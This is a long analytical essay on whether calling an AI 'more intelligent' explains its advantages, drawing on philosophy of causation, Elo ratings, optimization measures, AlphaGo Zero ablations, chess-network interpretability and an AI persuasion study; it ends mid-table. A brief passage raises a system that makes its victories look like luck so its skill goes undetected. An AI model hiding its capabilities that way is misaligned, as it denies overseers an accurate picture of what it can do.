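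Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit developed a related idea, program explanation, around 1990. When water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks, some particular molecule hits the glass hard enough to break the first bond. The temperature of the water ensured that some molecule or other would hit that hard, although the temperature itself did not strike the glass. In Jackson and Pettit's terms, the temperature "programs for" the cracking. If that molecule had been elsewhere, another would almost certainly have cracked the flask, but a person who knows only about the one molecule might think the flask would have survived.

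Intelligence might explain an AI's victories in the same way. Suppose an AI beats a human negotiator, and would also have won if its makers had used a different design with the same ability. The details of the actual design would then explain why it made the offers it did, and its ability would explain why it won. Philosophers divide explanations of human actions similarly. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person's belief leads them to hail a cab. The physical state of the brain may explain exactly how the arm moves, while the content of the belief explains why the movement counts as hailing a cab.

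Elliott Sober objected in 1999 that the particle-level account in Putnam's square peg example would still be an explanation, and a more detailed one. He argued that some people want the details, and that nothing about the world makes them wrong to want them. This seems right, so we can conclude from the example that a higher-level explanation can be better for a given question, but not that it is better for every purpose.

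A higher-level description also doesn't contain information about the future that is missing at the lower level. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has argued that it can. In a 2017 blog post, *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson works through one of Hoel's arguments using a system with eight states. States 1 to 7 all lead to state 1, and state 8 leads to itself. If all eight starting states are equally likely, knowing the starting state provides about 0.54 bits of information about the final one. Now group states 1 to 7 as A and call state 8 B. If A and B are equally likely, knowing which of them the system started in provides one bit.

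Aaronson replies that the gain comes from changing the odds. If the eight original states are equally likely, A is seven times as likely as B, and the figure for the grouped states is also 0.54 bits. Anyone who knows the exact state can work out whether it belongs to A or B, but someone who knows only that it belongs to A can't work out the exact state. The advantage of a higher-level explanation is that it omits details irrelevant to the question.

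### Whether dispositions do any work

Jackson had earlier co-written the main argument that dispositions cause nothing. *Three Theses about Dispositions* (Prior, Pargetter and Jackson, 1982) defends the claims that every disposition has a causal basis, is distinct from that basis and is causally inactive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dispositions* (2006) explains how the third claim follows from the other two.

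Suppose a fragile vase breaks when someone knocks it. If the world is deterministic, something about the vase, perhaps weak bonds between its molecules, must have been enough for the knock to break it. These bonds are the causal basis of its fragility. But fragility can't be the same property as having such bonds, because other fragile things have a different basis. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, gives the example of crystal wine glasses and eggshells, which are both fragile but have very different structures. If the bonds are enough to explain the breaking, "there is nothing left for any other properties of the object to do". Fragility is one of these other properties, so it does nothing to explain the breaking.

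Ned Block applied this kind of reasoning to the mind in 1990. According to popular belief, a bullfighter's cape provokes the bull because it is red. The cape is therefore provocative, meaning that it has some property that provokes bulls. On that account, the bull reacts to the cape's redness, not to its provocativeness. If intelligence is likewise the property of having something inside that produces clever behaviour, that something, rather than intelligence itself, would seem to cause the behaviour. One of Alexander's critics on LessWrong reached a similar conclusion, writing that for someone who has to build an intelligent system, "the summary evaporates because the details are what remain before you to manipulate".

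Beebee argues that treating such properties as causes counts the same cause twice. She invents the property of being a "letter-maker". Something is a letter-maker if it is in a state that her presence at the computer typically causes and that typically makes a letter appear on her screen. Her cat Fang has this property while standing on the "k" key. If Fang had not been a letter-maker at that moment, no "k" would have appeared. But the paw on the key made the "k" appear, and being a letter-maker contributed nothing more.

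The usual replies question the assumption that an event with one sufficient cause can't have others. Jonathan Schaffer points out that when a big round rock breaks a window, each half of the rock would have been enough to break it, and that cases like this are routine. McKitrick similarly rejects the principle that one complete explanation excludes all others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument, if it works, applies to any property that different physical structures can share, including those studied in biology, geology and meteorology. Some philosophers take this as evidence that the argument is wrong, and others reply that we still need to know how such properties could be causes. Aaronson thinks even committed reductionists can accept that he scratched his nose because it itched.

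Woodward's account suggests that it is a mistake to ask whether fragility has any effect beyond that of the molecular bonds, because a direct test would require making the vase less fragile while leaving all its bonds unchanged, which is impossible. The sensible test is to make the vase less fragile by, say, tempering the glass, and then drop it. If it survives, its fragility made a difference. Beebee thinks Woodward's approach probably answers the objection based on different structures, but she considers the letter-maker problem separate and harder.

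Kistler answers that problem too, by arguing that "fragile" refers to a real property of the vase through its typical effect, much as "the cause of the fire" can refer to a short circuit. Scientists may later describe the same property in other terms. This is a plausible view of fragility, but applying it to intelligence assumes that a single property underlies the AI system's various advantages. "Intelligence" would be misleading if those advantages had separate causes, just as "the cause of the fires" would be if each fire had started differently.

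The issue remains open, though McKitrick's *Are Dispositions Causally Relevant?* (2005) concludes that dispositions are causally relevant on the most plausible accounts of causal relevance. The question about AI does not depend entirely on who is right. Beebee herself maintains that properties which cause nothing can still be useful and add something to an explanation. Jackson and Pettit likewise designed program explanation for properties that do not produce the effect themselves. If the sceptics are right, "it won because it was intelligent" would mean that the system won because of something in it that many other designs would also have contained. That is a weaker claim than Alexander wanted to make, though stronger than Kruel allowed in his first post.

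### Horsepower

In 2022 the psychologist Steven Pinker debated Aaronson about whether larger language models would lead to AGI. Pinker thought the concept of general intelligence in AI was meaningless, and most descriptions of AGI were circular or "mystical". He made an exception for *g*, the general factor in human test scores, which he called a meaningful variable but not a mechanism. He compared it to horsepower, which is meaningful but "doesn't explain how cars move".

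Pinker is right about how cars move. A driver who asks how pressing a pedal makes the wheels turn will learn nothing from hearing that the car has 300 horsepower. But horsepower is a very good explanation of why one car beats another. If an engine delivers constant power P and wastes none of it, the time a car takes to go from rest to speed v is

t = mv² / 2P

where m is the car's mass. A car of 1,500 kilograms with 150 horsepower would reach 100 kilometres an hour in about 5.2 seconds. An otherwise identical car with 300 horsepower would take about 2.6 seconds. Real cars are slower because of air resistance, gear changes and slipping tyres, but the more powerful one would still win.

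This explanation is not circular, even though it explains a whole car's performance by a property of its whole engine. A mechanic can measure the engine's power on a test bench before the race. The more powerful vehicle can also lose. A 6,000-kilogram truck with 300 horsepower would need about 10.3 seconds and would lose to the 150-horsepower car. And a mechanic can raise an engine's power and see whether the car now wins.

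The formula contains no information about pistons, batteries or fuel. It makes little difference whether the extra power comes from a larger engine, a turbocharger or an electric motor, provided that the car's mass stays the same. This makes horsepower a convenient variable, but not every number that sums up several things has this advantage. In 2004, Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines gave the example of total cholesterol, which includes two kinds, LDL and HDL, that doctors believed had opposite effects on heart disease. A rise in a patient's total cholesterol therefore had no single predicted effect, because the effect depended on which kind rose.

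It is much better to ask whether intelligence is more like horsepower or total cholesterol than to ask whether it is a mechanism. A commenter on *The Futility of Intelligence* came close to asking this. The commenter imagined simulating a battle in full detail, including the generals' minds, and giving the general with more "tactical ability" extra processing time and memory. But the commenter noted that some algorithms do worse with more processing because they start fitting accidental details of the data. If every change that made a mind better at war also made it better at science and business, intelligence would resemble horsepower. If one change improved its science and another its tactics, intelligence would resemble total cholesterol, and more intelligence would have no single effect.

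Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, avoids this difficulty by imagining an AI that says whatever Einstein would have said but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. In Woodward's terms, this is close to an ideal intervention, because only the speed of thought changes.

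Pinker replied that a thousandfold speed-up would be a "rounding error" in a search through all possible scientific theories, because the number of theories grows exponentially with their complexity. For example, if each additional unit of complexity doubles the number of theories, a search that is a thousand times faster reaches only about ten units further, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. He thought progress depends on looking in the right part of the space, which depends on the quality of the intelligence. Aaronson answered that his imaginary AI would be as good as Einstein at finding shortcuts and also a thousand times faster.

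Aaronson's argument is stronger than Pinker's. He can show that some property of a whole system could explain an advantage over human physicists without defining general intelligence. But the property in his example is speed of thought, which is easier to define than general intelligence. Pinker's remark that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein" also limits what the example can show, because thinking faster would have brought Einstein to his conclusions about world government sooner without improving them.

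Downes argues that even the comparison with cars gives the concept of intelligence too much credit. He observes that most definitions of intelligence list what an intelligent being can do, which is like defining a car as something that goes forwards and backwards, turns and stops. But a car's engine explains its ability to travel a certain distance, and physics explains why the engine works. If the car stops, we can also explain what went wrong, such as an empty tank. In Downes's view, the usual accounts of intelligence offer no such explanations because they treat the mind as a black box, so "intelligence" becomes an empty word.

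He is right that this is a serious gap, but it doesn't follow that the word explains nothing. Long before anyone knew how muscles contract, farmers knew that some horses could pull more than others, and they could correctly explain that a horse had won a pulling contest because it was stronger. But they didn't understand in detail when a strong horse would fail. Someone who knows how an engine works can predict that it will stop without fuel or air, even if no one has ever tested this, whereas knowing only that a system is intelligent leaves us to discover its weaknesses by watching it fail.

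### What a good same-level explanation needs

As with fitness, there should be evidence for the cause apart from the win it explains. An explanation of why an expected win didn't happen also needs independent evidence. Kistler recalls that when some things were found to get heavier as they burned, believers in phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, suggested that it had negative weight. They had no other evidence for this. By contrast, a physicist who says that an object fell more slowly than expected because of air resistance can measure the air resistance. Someone who says that an AI lost a contest through bad luck, despite its superior intelligence, likewise needs evidence of the bad luck apart from the loss.

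It should also be possible to rule out rival causes. With two cars, this means checking that they had the same mass, similar tyres and equally good drivers. This is harder with an AI because people disagree about what counts as a rival cause. One commenter who defended the idea of an intelligence advantage listed unlimited memory, immunity to boredom, direct access to databases and the ability to integrate the output of other AIs. The commenter used "greater intelligence" to mean the general tendency to win through such behaviour rather than through external resources. Under this broad definition, having more money or weapons would be a rival cause, but not needing sleep would be part of intelligence. Alexander's defence works best with a narrower definition that treats speed, memory and knowledge as possible rivals. He had already treated knowledge this way when he compared an AI with a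 time traveller in Rome.

Finally, the explanation should support claims about what would happen if the variable changed, and over what range. Alexander extended his comparison with animals to five-year-old children, who he said would also be terrible generals, though better than dogs or chimpanzees. He called his belief in an AI's advantage "just the antiprediction" that the pattern up to an IQ of about 100 continues above it. But comparing species doesn't show what changing intelligence alone would do, since a dog differs from a human in many other ways. A relationship that holds over one range can also fail beyond it. For example, doubling a family car's horsepower makes it accelerate much faster from a stop, but doubling it again may only make the wheels spin.

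## Predicting who wins without knowing how

Kruel charged that people who attribute an AGI's advantage to intelligence "can make no new predictions". Yudkowsky had answered that charge more than three years earlier, in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He asked what he could mean by calling Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, a highly intelligent player when he had no idea what moves Kasparov would make.

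Yudkowsky made the puzzle harder by giving Kasparov an opponent, "Mr. G", who is a grandmaster but no candidate for world champion. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to notice the difference between them. If he had to guess either player's next move, he would name the best move he could see, so his guess would be the same for both. Yet he believed that Kasparov was the better player, and so he predicted that Kasparov would win. An enormous number of final positions would count as a win for Kasparov, but a draw or a win for Mr. G would prove Yudkowsky wrong.

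Yudkowsky's other example was a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict whether the friend will turn left or right at any junction, but he can predict that they will reach the airport, and he would predict the same if the friend lived in another part of the city. He needs to know that the friend has the goal of getting him to his flight, enough skill at planning to do it, and knowledge of the city. That knowledge depends partly on which city they are in, because with the same goal and skill she might get lost in a town she had never visited.

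Someone who believes an agent is intelligent can also rule out some of its steps. Yudkowsky could guess that Kasparov would not make a move that let his opponent checkmate him on the next turn. A commenter under *The Futility of Intelligence* imagined trying to thwart a superintelligence and tripping on a rock at the key moment. The commenter would expect the superintelligence to have put a handful of trick rocks in just the right places, because filling the whole area with them would be wasteful.

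### Pinballs, coins and thermostats

One reader objected that a pinball is just as predictable. Nobody can calculate its path off the bumpers, but everyone knows that gravity, which isn't intelligent, will bring it to the hole at the bottom. According to AI Impacts, a research group, the uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so after 12 bounces an error that started at the size of an atom is as large as the disks the ball is hitting. Coins, which aren't intelligent either, raise the same difficulty. Nobody can predict a single fair flip, but in 1,000 flips the number of heads will almost certainly be between 450 and 550.

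With coins, though, the forecast of the total follows from the forecasts of the single flips, because each flip has a 50% chance of heads whatever the other flips do. Yudkowsky showed with a thought experiment that chess is different. He imagined writing down, for every position, how likely he thought Kasparov was to make each possible move. A computer would then choose its moves at random with those probabilities. In any position, Yudkowsky's forecast of the computer's next move would be the same as his forecast of Kasparov's, but he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov. If the computer made a strange move, it would probably be a blunder, but Kasparov would probably have seen something that Yudkowsky missed.

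So the belief that Kasparov will win contains information that is missing from the forecasts of his individual moves. He chooses the moves because they lead to a win. Choosing actions for their outcome also makes a difference when something gets in the way. If roadworks close a street, the friend takes another route to the airport, but if someone plugs the hole in the pinball machine, the ball comes to rest somewhere else.

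A thermostat is a harder case for Yudkowsky. If I set one to 20°C, I can predict next week's room temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, because the thermostat will compensate for a cold night or a room full of guests. Another reader used this example to argue that such predictions are not mysterious, since every control system behaves this way. That seems right, so being able to predict the outcome but not the steps does not prove intelligence. Yudkowsky had conceded this. He thought "intelligence" too narrow a word for all such cases and preferred "optimization process", which also covers natural selection. But a thermostat can reach only one kind of target, by one or two means, while the argument about AGI concerns a system that could reach many kinds.

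### What a chess rating predicts

Chess players have an exact way of stating how much better one player is than another. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised a rating system that the international chess federation, FIDE, adopted in 1970. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If A's rating is 100 points higher, the exponent is −0.25. Since 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, A's expected score is 1/1.56, or 64%. With a gap of 200 points it is 1/1.32, or 76%, and with a gap of 400 points it is 1/1.1, or 91%. (The official table of FIDE (2023) has 92% for the largest gap, because Elo calculated it from a slightly different curve.) An expected score of 76% over 100 games could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws. The formula doesn't distinguish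 between these, and it contains nothing at all about moves.

FIDE calculates chess ratings from game results. After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is 20 for most established players. Someone who beats an opponent rated 200 points higher gains about 15 points, and someone who loses to that opponent drops about 5. If a rating only summarized last year's games, it would be circular to say that a player won those games because of her high rating. But a rating also predicts next month's game against a stranger. Suppose that A's rating is 200 points above B's and B's is 200 points above C's. The formula then gives A an expected score of 91% against C, even if they have never met, and that forecast could easily be wrong.

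Elo forecasts were slightly wrong for years. Sonas (2011), in *The Elo rating system*, checked them against 1.54 million games. Players with a 240-point advantage were forecast to score 80% but scored about 76%, and those with a 180-point advantage were forecast to score 73% but scored about 70%. The curve relating rating gaps to expected scores had the right shape, but the ratings were too spread out. When Sonas multiplied every gap by 5/6, the forecasts matched the results very well.

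In March 2024, FIDE corrected the ratings themselves by moving those between 1000 and 2000 two-fifths of the way towards 2000, as Milvang (2024) explains in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*. A player rated 1500 went up to 1700 without getting any better at chess. A rating estimates the skill that causes wins but does not cause them itself, just as a barometer reading predicts a storm without causing it. Yudkowsky's answer refutes the claim that "intelligent" predicts nothing, but a word can predict something without naming a cause.

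Ratings help separate skill from another possible cause of winning, the advantage of moving first. Milvang analysed 7.7 million games and found that having the white pieces is worth about 19 rating points when the players' average rating is 1800, and about 36 when it is 2400. At the higher level, White would score about 55% against an equally skilled opponent. A 200-point rating lead is therefore a much bigger advantage than having White.

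### When one number is not enough

Elo's formula uses one number per player to predict the result of every pairing. This works only if the game is transitive, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard exception. If three players always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively and meet equally often, they end up with equal ratings. The formula then gives each player a 50% chance of beating either of the others, although the winner of every match is certain. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) calls the ratings in such games "entirely uninformative".

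Elo ratings can also be badly misleading. Suppose Rock scores 76% against Scissors, Scissors 76% against Paper, and Paper 76% against Rock. If the organisers never schedule Rock against Paper, Rock's rating will settle about 200 points above Scissors's and 400 above Paper's. The formula will then give Rock a 91% score against Paper, when the true figure is 24%. If the organisers instead leave out the games between Scissors and Paper, Paper will come top. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that whenever the true chances don't fit on a single scale, there are two schedules that lead to different final ratings for the same players.

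Problems of this kind also affect the rating of AI systems. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes a case in which one of three agents usually beats the other two, yet gets the same rating as an agent that beats only one opponent. Adding near-copies of an agent to the pool can also make the forecasts much worse. According to *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022), the computer game StarCraft II is not transitive, and the ratings can misrank players even in some transitive games. Chess is not perfectly transitive either. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) used more than a billion online games and found that players have more trouble raising their ratings at levels where such circular relationships are common.

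This matters for the claim about AGI because "more intelligent" ranks systems in a single order, as ratings do. If war or commerce is more like rock-paper-scissors than like chess, a system could rank above humans overall and still lose regularly to one human strategy.

Even a perfect chess rating predicts only chess results. We can't use Kasparov's rating to predict how he would do at Go, let alone in business, without separate evidence that skill carries over from one domain to another. Critics who say that winning one game proves nothing about others are therefore right about ratings. A rating also requires past results, and in 2012 no AGI existed to have any, so Alexander had to rely on his comparison of humans with dogs and small children.

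### Optimization in bits

Yudkowsky also proposed a measure that could apply to any domain. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, published two days after the essay about Kasparov, he started by ranking all possible outcomes by how much the agent wants them. The next step is to find what fraction of them are at least as good as the outcome the agent achieved. If that fraction is p, the agent's optimization power is

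log₂(1/p)

bits. An agent that gets the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes has hit a target that makes up 2/8 of the possibilities, which is worth 2 bits. Someone who opens a lock with 1,024 combinations at the first attempt has achieved something that random dialling would achieve once in 1,024 attempts. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, this is worth 10 bits. A one-in-a-million result is worth 19.9.

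The lock suggests that this measures a result rather than a cause. The person who opened it may have picked it, known the combination, paid a locksmith or simply been lucky, and the score is 10 bits in every case. A commenter raised this objection at once, asking what distinguishes optimization power from wealth and power, "which also allow people to achieve apriori unlikely goals". Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with the number of bits in any one domain. He defined it as "efficient cross-domain optimization", and suggested measuring efficiency by dividing the bits by the resources used. That would lower the score of the person who paid a locksmith, but not the score of the person who already knew the combination, because using that knowledge takes almost no resources.

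In a more extreme example from the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an agent has two buttons. One brings about the best possible world by the agent's standards, and the other produces a taco. Pressing the first counts as vastly more optimization, though both are equally easy to press. The commenter who invented the buttons called the measure "behaviorist" because it depends on the resulting state of the world and not on how the agent brought it about. The score also depends on what would have happened without the agent. Getting a taco is an achievement in a desert but not in Berkeley, so the agent's score can change with its surroundings even if the agent stays the same.

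A high score may also require very little ability. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* compared subtraction with a logical puzzle that has no known efficient general method. The two problems can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either. A pocket calculator that does the subtraction then scores as many bits as a machine that could solve every such puzzle.

One concern in the post itself is that an AI might find a solution that is 10,000 bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, in which case the AI would be nothing to fear. A reader replied that this depends on the problem. If half of all possible solutions are at least 99% as good as the best one, a single bit is enough to reach them, and 100 more can't achieve much. This is a fair defence of the measure, but it means that we can't predict how much an AI would gain over humans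 just from the number of bits it can produce.

Someone might still use the measure as chess players use ratings, by averaging an agent's scores over many tasks to predict how it will do on new ones. This would measure a tendency, and the predictions could be good, but it would not show what in the agent produces the tendency.

### Working out what the agent wants

All these predictions require knowledge of the agent's goal. Kasparov, for example, might deliberately lose to a child. The people who built Deep Blue knew its goal because they had programmed it to seek winning positions. As Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains, they could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves.

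When the goal is unknown, an observer may invent one to fit the result. Suppose 30 coin flips produce a random-looking sequence. The chance of exactly that sequence is about one in a billion, so a mind that wanted it would have achieved 30 bits of optimization. But anyone could say the same of whatever sequence came up. Yudkowsky's solution was to count how much evidence an observer uses to infer that there is an agent, what it wants, and how capable it is. The theory is worth having only if it then predicts enough of the remaining evidence to make up for what was used.

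For example, someone watching a delivery van might notice that its first three trips end at the same bakery, each by a different route. They can use those three trips to form the guess that the driver is heading for the bakery, then test it on the next seven. By contrast, we don't need a goal to explain a coin that always lands heads, because "the coin always lands heads" predicts the results just as well.

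This answer works well when there are early trips to watch. It helps less with a new kind of AI whose goals nobody knows, because "it will get what it wants" then predicts no particular event. The claim that an AGI would beat humans in a specified contest avoids this problem by assuming that the AGI is trying to win.

### The general who wins four battles

Past results can also be due to luck, as the LessWrong example of a general who wins four seemingly even battles and calls himself a genius was meant to show. Alexander estimated a 93% chance that the general was skilled, assuming that skill and luck were equally likely at the start. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, shows how much the estimate depends on this assumption.

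If a skilled general always wins, the four victories multiply the odds in favour of skill by 16, so even odds become 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. If a skilled general wins each battle only 80% of the time, the probability falls to 87%.

But brilliant generals may be rare. Suppose that only one in 100 is skilled, and take 1,600 generals who each fight four battles. All 16 skilled ones win every time. Of the 1,584 ordinary ones, a sixteenth, or 99, should do the same by luck. Only 16 of the 115 generals with perfect records, or about 14%, are then skilled. The same evidence as before now supports nearly the opposite conclusion. Alexander's critic had pressed him on this, asking whether a certain share of generals actually have the property he had in mind.

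Each further victory doubles the odds that a general is skilled, which is one bit of evidence. Ten in a row, which an ordinary general has a 1-in-1,024 chance of achieving, would raise the probability of skill from 1% to about 91%. Few generals fight ten evenly matched battles, whereas a chess player may play hundreds of rated games, so people can be much more confident about Kasparov's skill than about Lee's.

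Survivorship bias is the mistake of drawing conclusions from visible successes while overlooking failures that have disappeared. Readers of military history learn about the 115 generals with perfect records and hardly any of the other 1,485, so they can easily overestimate how common skill is. Alexander's critic pointed out that investment companies exploit this bias by starting many funds, advertising the ones with the best results and quietly closing the worst. If a company starts 16 funds that each have an even chance of beating the market in any given year, it can expect one of them to beat it four years in a row.

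The best remedy is to forecast the next result. If skill and luck were equally likely at the start, a general with four victories has a 97% chance of winning a fifth even battle. If only one general in 100 is skilled, the chance is 57%. These forecasts differ enough that the next battles of a few dozen such generals would show which assumption was closer to the truth. Sonas ran a similar test for chess in 2010, giving statisticians the results of 65,000 games and challenging them to predict 7,800 others better than Elo's system could.

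Stories told afterwards provide much less evidence. The general in the example can give plenty of reasons why he won, but so could a lucky general, and under Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely either way should not change our estimate of his skill. One commenter recommended writing predictions down and comparing them with events, because it takes far more luck to fulfil a detailed prediction than to think of a convincing story later. The same commenter noted that this method assumes the system is trying to demonstrate its intelligence, and that skill is much harder to detect in a system that tries to make its victories look like luck.

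## What a lower-level account of an AI's advantage contains

Kruel complained in 2012 that the supposed intelligence advantage lacked any specified mechanisms, but others were already proposing some. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) lists about a dozen things that might help a digital mind outdo humans. A digital mind is either an AGI or an upload, meaning a human mind copied into software. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar list of ten in *Superintelligence* (2014), which AI Impacts reproduces in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

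Both lists mix lower-level explanations with same-level ones, such as never getting tired.

### Speed, memory, copying and better algorithms

Speed appears at both levels. Bostrom points out that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs through about two billion cycles. That is a fact about parts. Speed of thought is a property of the whole mind, and how much of it the faster parts provide depends on how the mind organises its work. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, which covers programs that divide their work among several processors. If a fraction f of the work can run in parallel, then n processors speed up the program by a factor of

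1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 90% of the work can run in parallel, 1,000 processors make the program only about 9.9 times as fast, because the other tenth still has to run one step at a time. Someone can predict how much adding processors will help from the fraction of the work that can run in parallel, but not from the statement that an AI "thinks faster".

Working memory is one of the capacities that make up thinking, so citing it moves the explanation down a level. Bostrom says human working memory holds only four or five chunks of information at a time. The commenter on *The Futility of Intelligence* who imagined a superintelligence placing trick rocks suggested that humans may miss good ideas for "really banal reasons", such as having about seven memory slots rather than 15, or living 70 years rather than 140. But this account doesn't explain how extra slots would turn into better plans. The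 same commenter imagined that a visitor from a duplicate Earth where everyone has 15 slots might take over our world, or might be arrested at a riot and never appear in the news again.

Freedom from fatigue is a same-level property, but Sotala also describes a mechanism that could produce it. Someone could save a copy of an upload while it is rested, delete the upload when it begins to tire, and start the rested copy in its place.

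Copying explains what a group of AIs can do. Sotala notes that an American child costs over $200,000 to raise and takes two or three decades to become productive, whereas a digital mind can be copied for the price of the hardware. A thousand copies might win a contest that one would lose, although no copy is more intelligent than the original. Bostrom adds that a billion copies could synchronise their databases periodically, so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the previous hour. This is close to a mechanism because it specifies what passes between the copies and when the process would fail. Bostrom notes that synchronising requires a standard format, so it would not work between machines that lack one.

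"Better algorithms" may describe a mechanism or only label a result. If "better" only means "more likely to win", saying that an AI won because it had a better algorithm is another dormitive explanation. Naming the algorithm avoids this. Sotala reports that computers improved at a standard production-planning problem by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003, and that a factor of about 1,000 came from hardware and 43,000 from algorithms. Running the old algorithm on the new machine would test such a split.

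Bostrom also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book. A speed superintelligence does what a human can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice can't do at all. The guide gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner. It isn't obvious what multiplying a mind's quality by ten would mean.

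Quality is what most people mean when they call an AI "more intelligent", and it is the only one of these forms that Bostrom defines purely by results. Like Alexander, he illustrates it by comparing humans with other animals. That comparison may persuade us that such minds are possible, but it doesn't explain how one would work.

A later paper by Sotala, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), goes further by dividing expertise into pattern recognition and mental simulation. An experienced firefighter uses pattern recognition to identify a typical garage fire and know at once what to do. In an unfamiliar rescue, the firefighter uses mental simulation, imagining the harness attached in different places to work out which would be dangerous. The division also suggests where experience won't help. People learn to recognise useful patterns only where the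 world is regular and they find out whether they were right, which is why weather forecasters become experts and stockbrokers mostly don't.

### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

Some game-playing programs have separate parts for these two activities, so their makers can remove one and see what happens. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how the program works.

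A neural network looks at the board and produces a probability for each possible move, together with a forecast of who will win. A search procedure then explores what might happen next. Each simulated line of play starts from the current position, and at every step the search picks the move with the highest total of two numbers. One is the average forecast from earlier simulations that went through that move. The other is a bonus proportional to

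P / (1 + N)

where P is the probability the network gave the move and N is how many times the search has already tried it. Suppose the network gives one move 40% and another 10%. The search will favour the 40% move at first, but after seven tries its bonus is proportional to 0.40/8, or 0.05, against 0.10 for the untried move. The search will then turn to the other move unless the first has been producing clearly better forecasts. During training, the program ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds and favoured the moves it had tried most often.

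The search also teaches the network. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity as small as possible:

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a forecast v that differs from the actual result z. The second penalises move probabilities p that differ from those produced by the search, π, and the third discourages large values in the network's settings θ. A better network improves the search, and training on the improved search's output then improves the network.

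In a tournament with five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero earned an Elo rating of 5,185. Its network playing alone, by choosing the most probable move, earned 3,055. Elo's formula implies that, with this gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would score about five points in a million games against the complete program. But the network alone was still a strong player, with an expected score of about 37% against AlphaGo Fan, the version that had beaten the European champion in 2015. AlphaGo Fan had a rating of 3,144 and ran on 176 graphics chips.

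The experiment shows that removing the search from the finished program makes it far weaker. This doesn't mean that the network contributed 3,055 points and the search 2,130, because the zero on an Elo scale is arbitrary and the two parts depend on each other. The search relies on the network to suggest moves and judge positions, and the network became good by learning from the search.

DeepMind also found that giving the older AlphaGo network a newer architecture added over 600 points to its rating, and that combining its separate networks for choosing moves and forecasting winners added about 600 more. More hardware doesn't explain the improvement, since AlphaGo Zero used four of Google's specialised chips when it beat AlphaGo Lee, which used 48, by 100 games to 0. Better imitation of experts doesn't explain it either, since a second network, trained on human games, was better at predicting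 professionals' moves but produced a weaker player.

### Inside a chess network

Silver and colleagues described the network alone as playing "without using any lookahead". Researchers have since found that a similarly trained network, used in the leading chess engine Leela Chess Zero, does look ahead. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found signs that it represents its own move after the next one. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the finding to the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though the evidence is weak at that distance.

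The main method is activation patching. Researchers alter the board slightly so that the best move changes, and record the network's internal activity. They then copy the activity for a single square into the network's processing of the original board. If the network becomes much less confident in the right move, the activity at that square mattered. Squares that a piece would reach only several moves later often matter a great deal. Cruz also found that the network considers alternative lines of play, and that damaging its information about one often makes it choose another.

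AlphaGo Zero's network has a different design from Leela's and plays a different game, so it may work differently. But the Leela results show that a network can still do some search internally after the external search is removed. Dividing a system into "network" and "search" can therefore be correct and still leave much of the mechanism unexplained.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if its processing stopped after each of its 15 layers. In their tournament, the network's rating rose from 351 before the first layer to 1,082 after the eleventh and 2,268 after the last. They also found thousands of chess puzzles in which the network would have played the winning move if stopped after a middle layer, but played something else after the last. In 87% of these the solution involved a sacrifice, and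 in about two-thirds the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one.

The look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. In 97% of them, the part of the network that forecasts the winner rated the position after the correct move higher. A bias in the late layers toward safe play changed the choice of move. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal activity to counteract that bias, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong.

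No one could have predicted these failures from a chess rating. Downes complained that "intelligence" leaves us unable to say when a system will break down, and here a lower-level account lets us do that. It also explains why the flaw exists. The final layer does most of the overriding but adds about 600 rating points overall, so overriding makes the network stronger in most games and makes it miss brilliant moves in a few.

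### Why chatbots out-persuade champion debaters

Persuasion is a less artificial contest, and researchers have tried to find out what makes AI good at it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, each instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table shows the effects of several differences in the models or their instructions.

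| Difference | Extra persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training, with the same later training in conversation | 1.8 |
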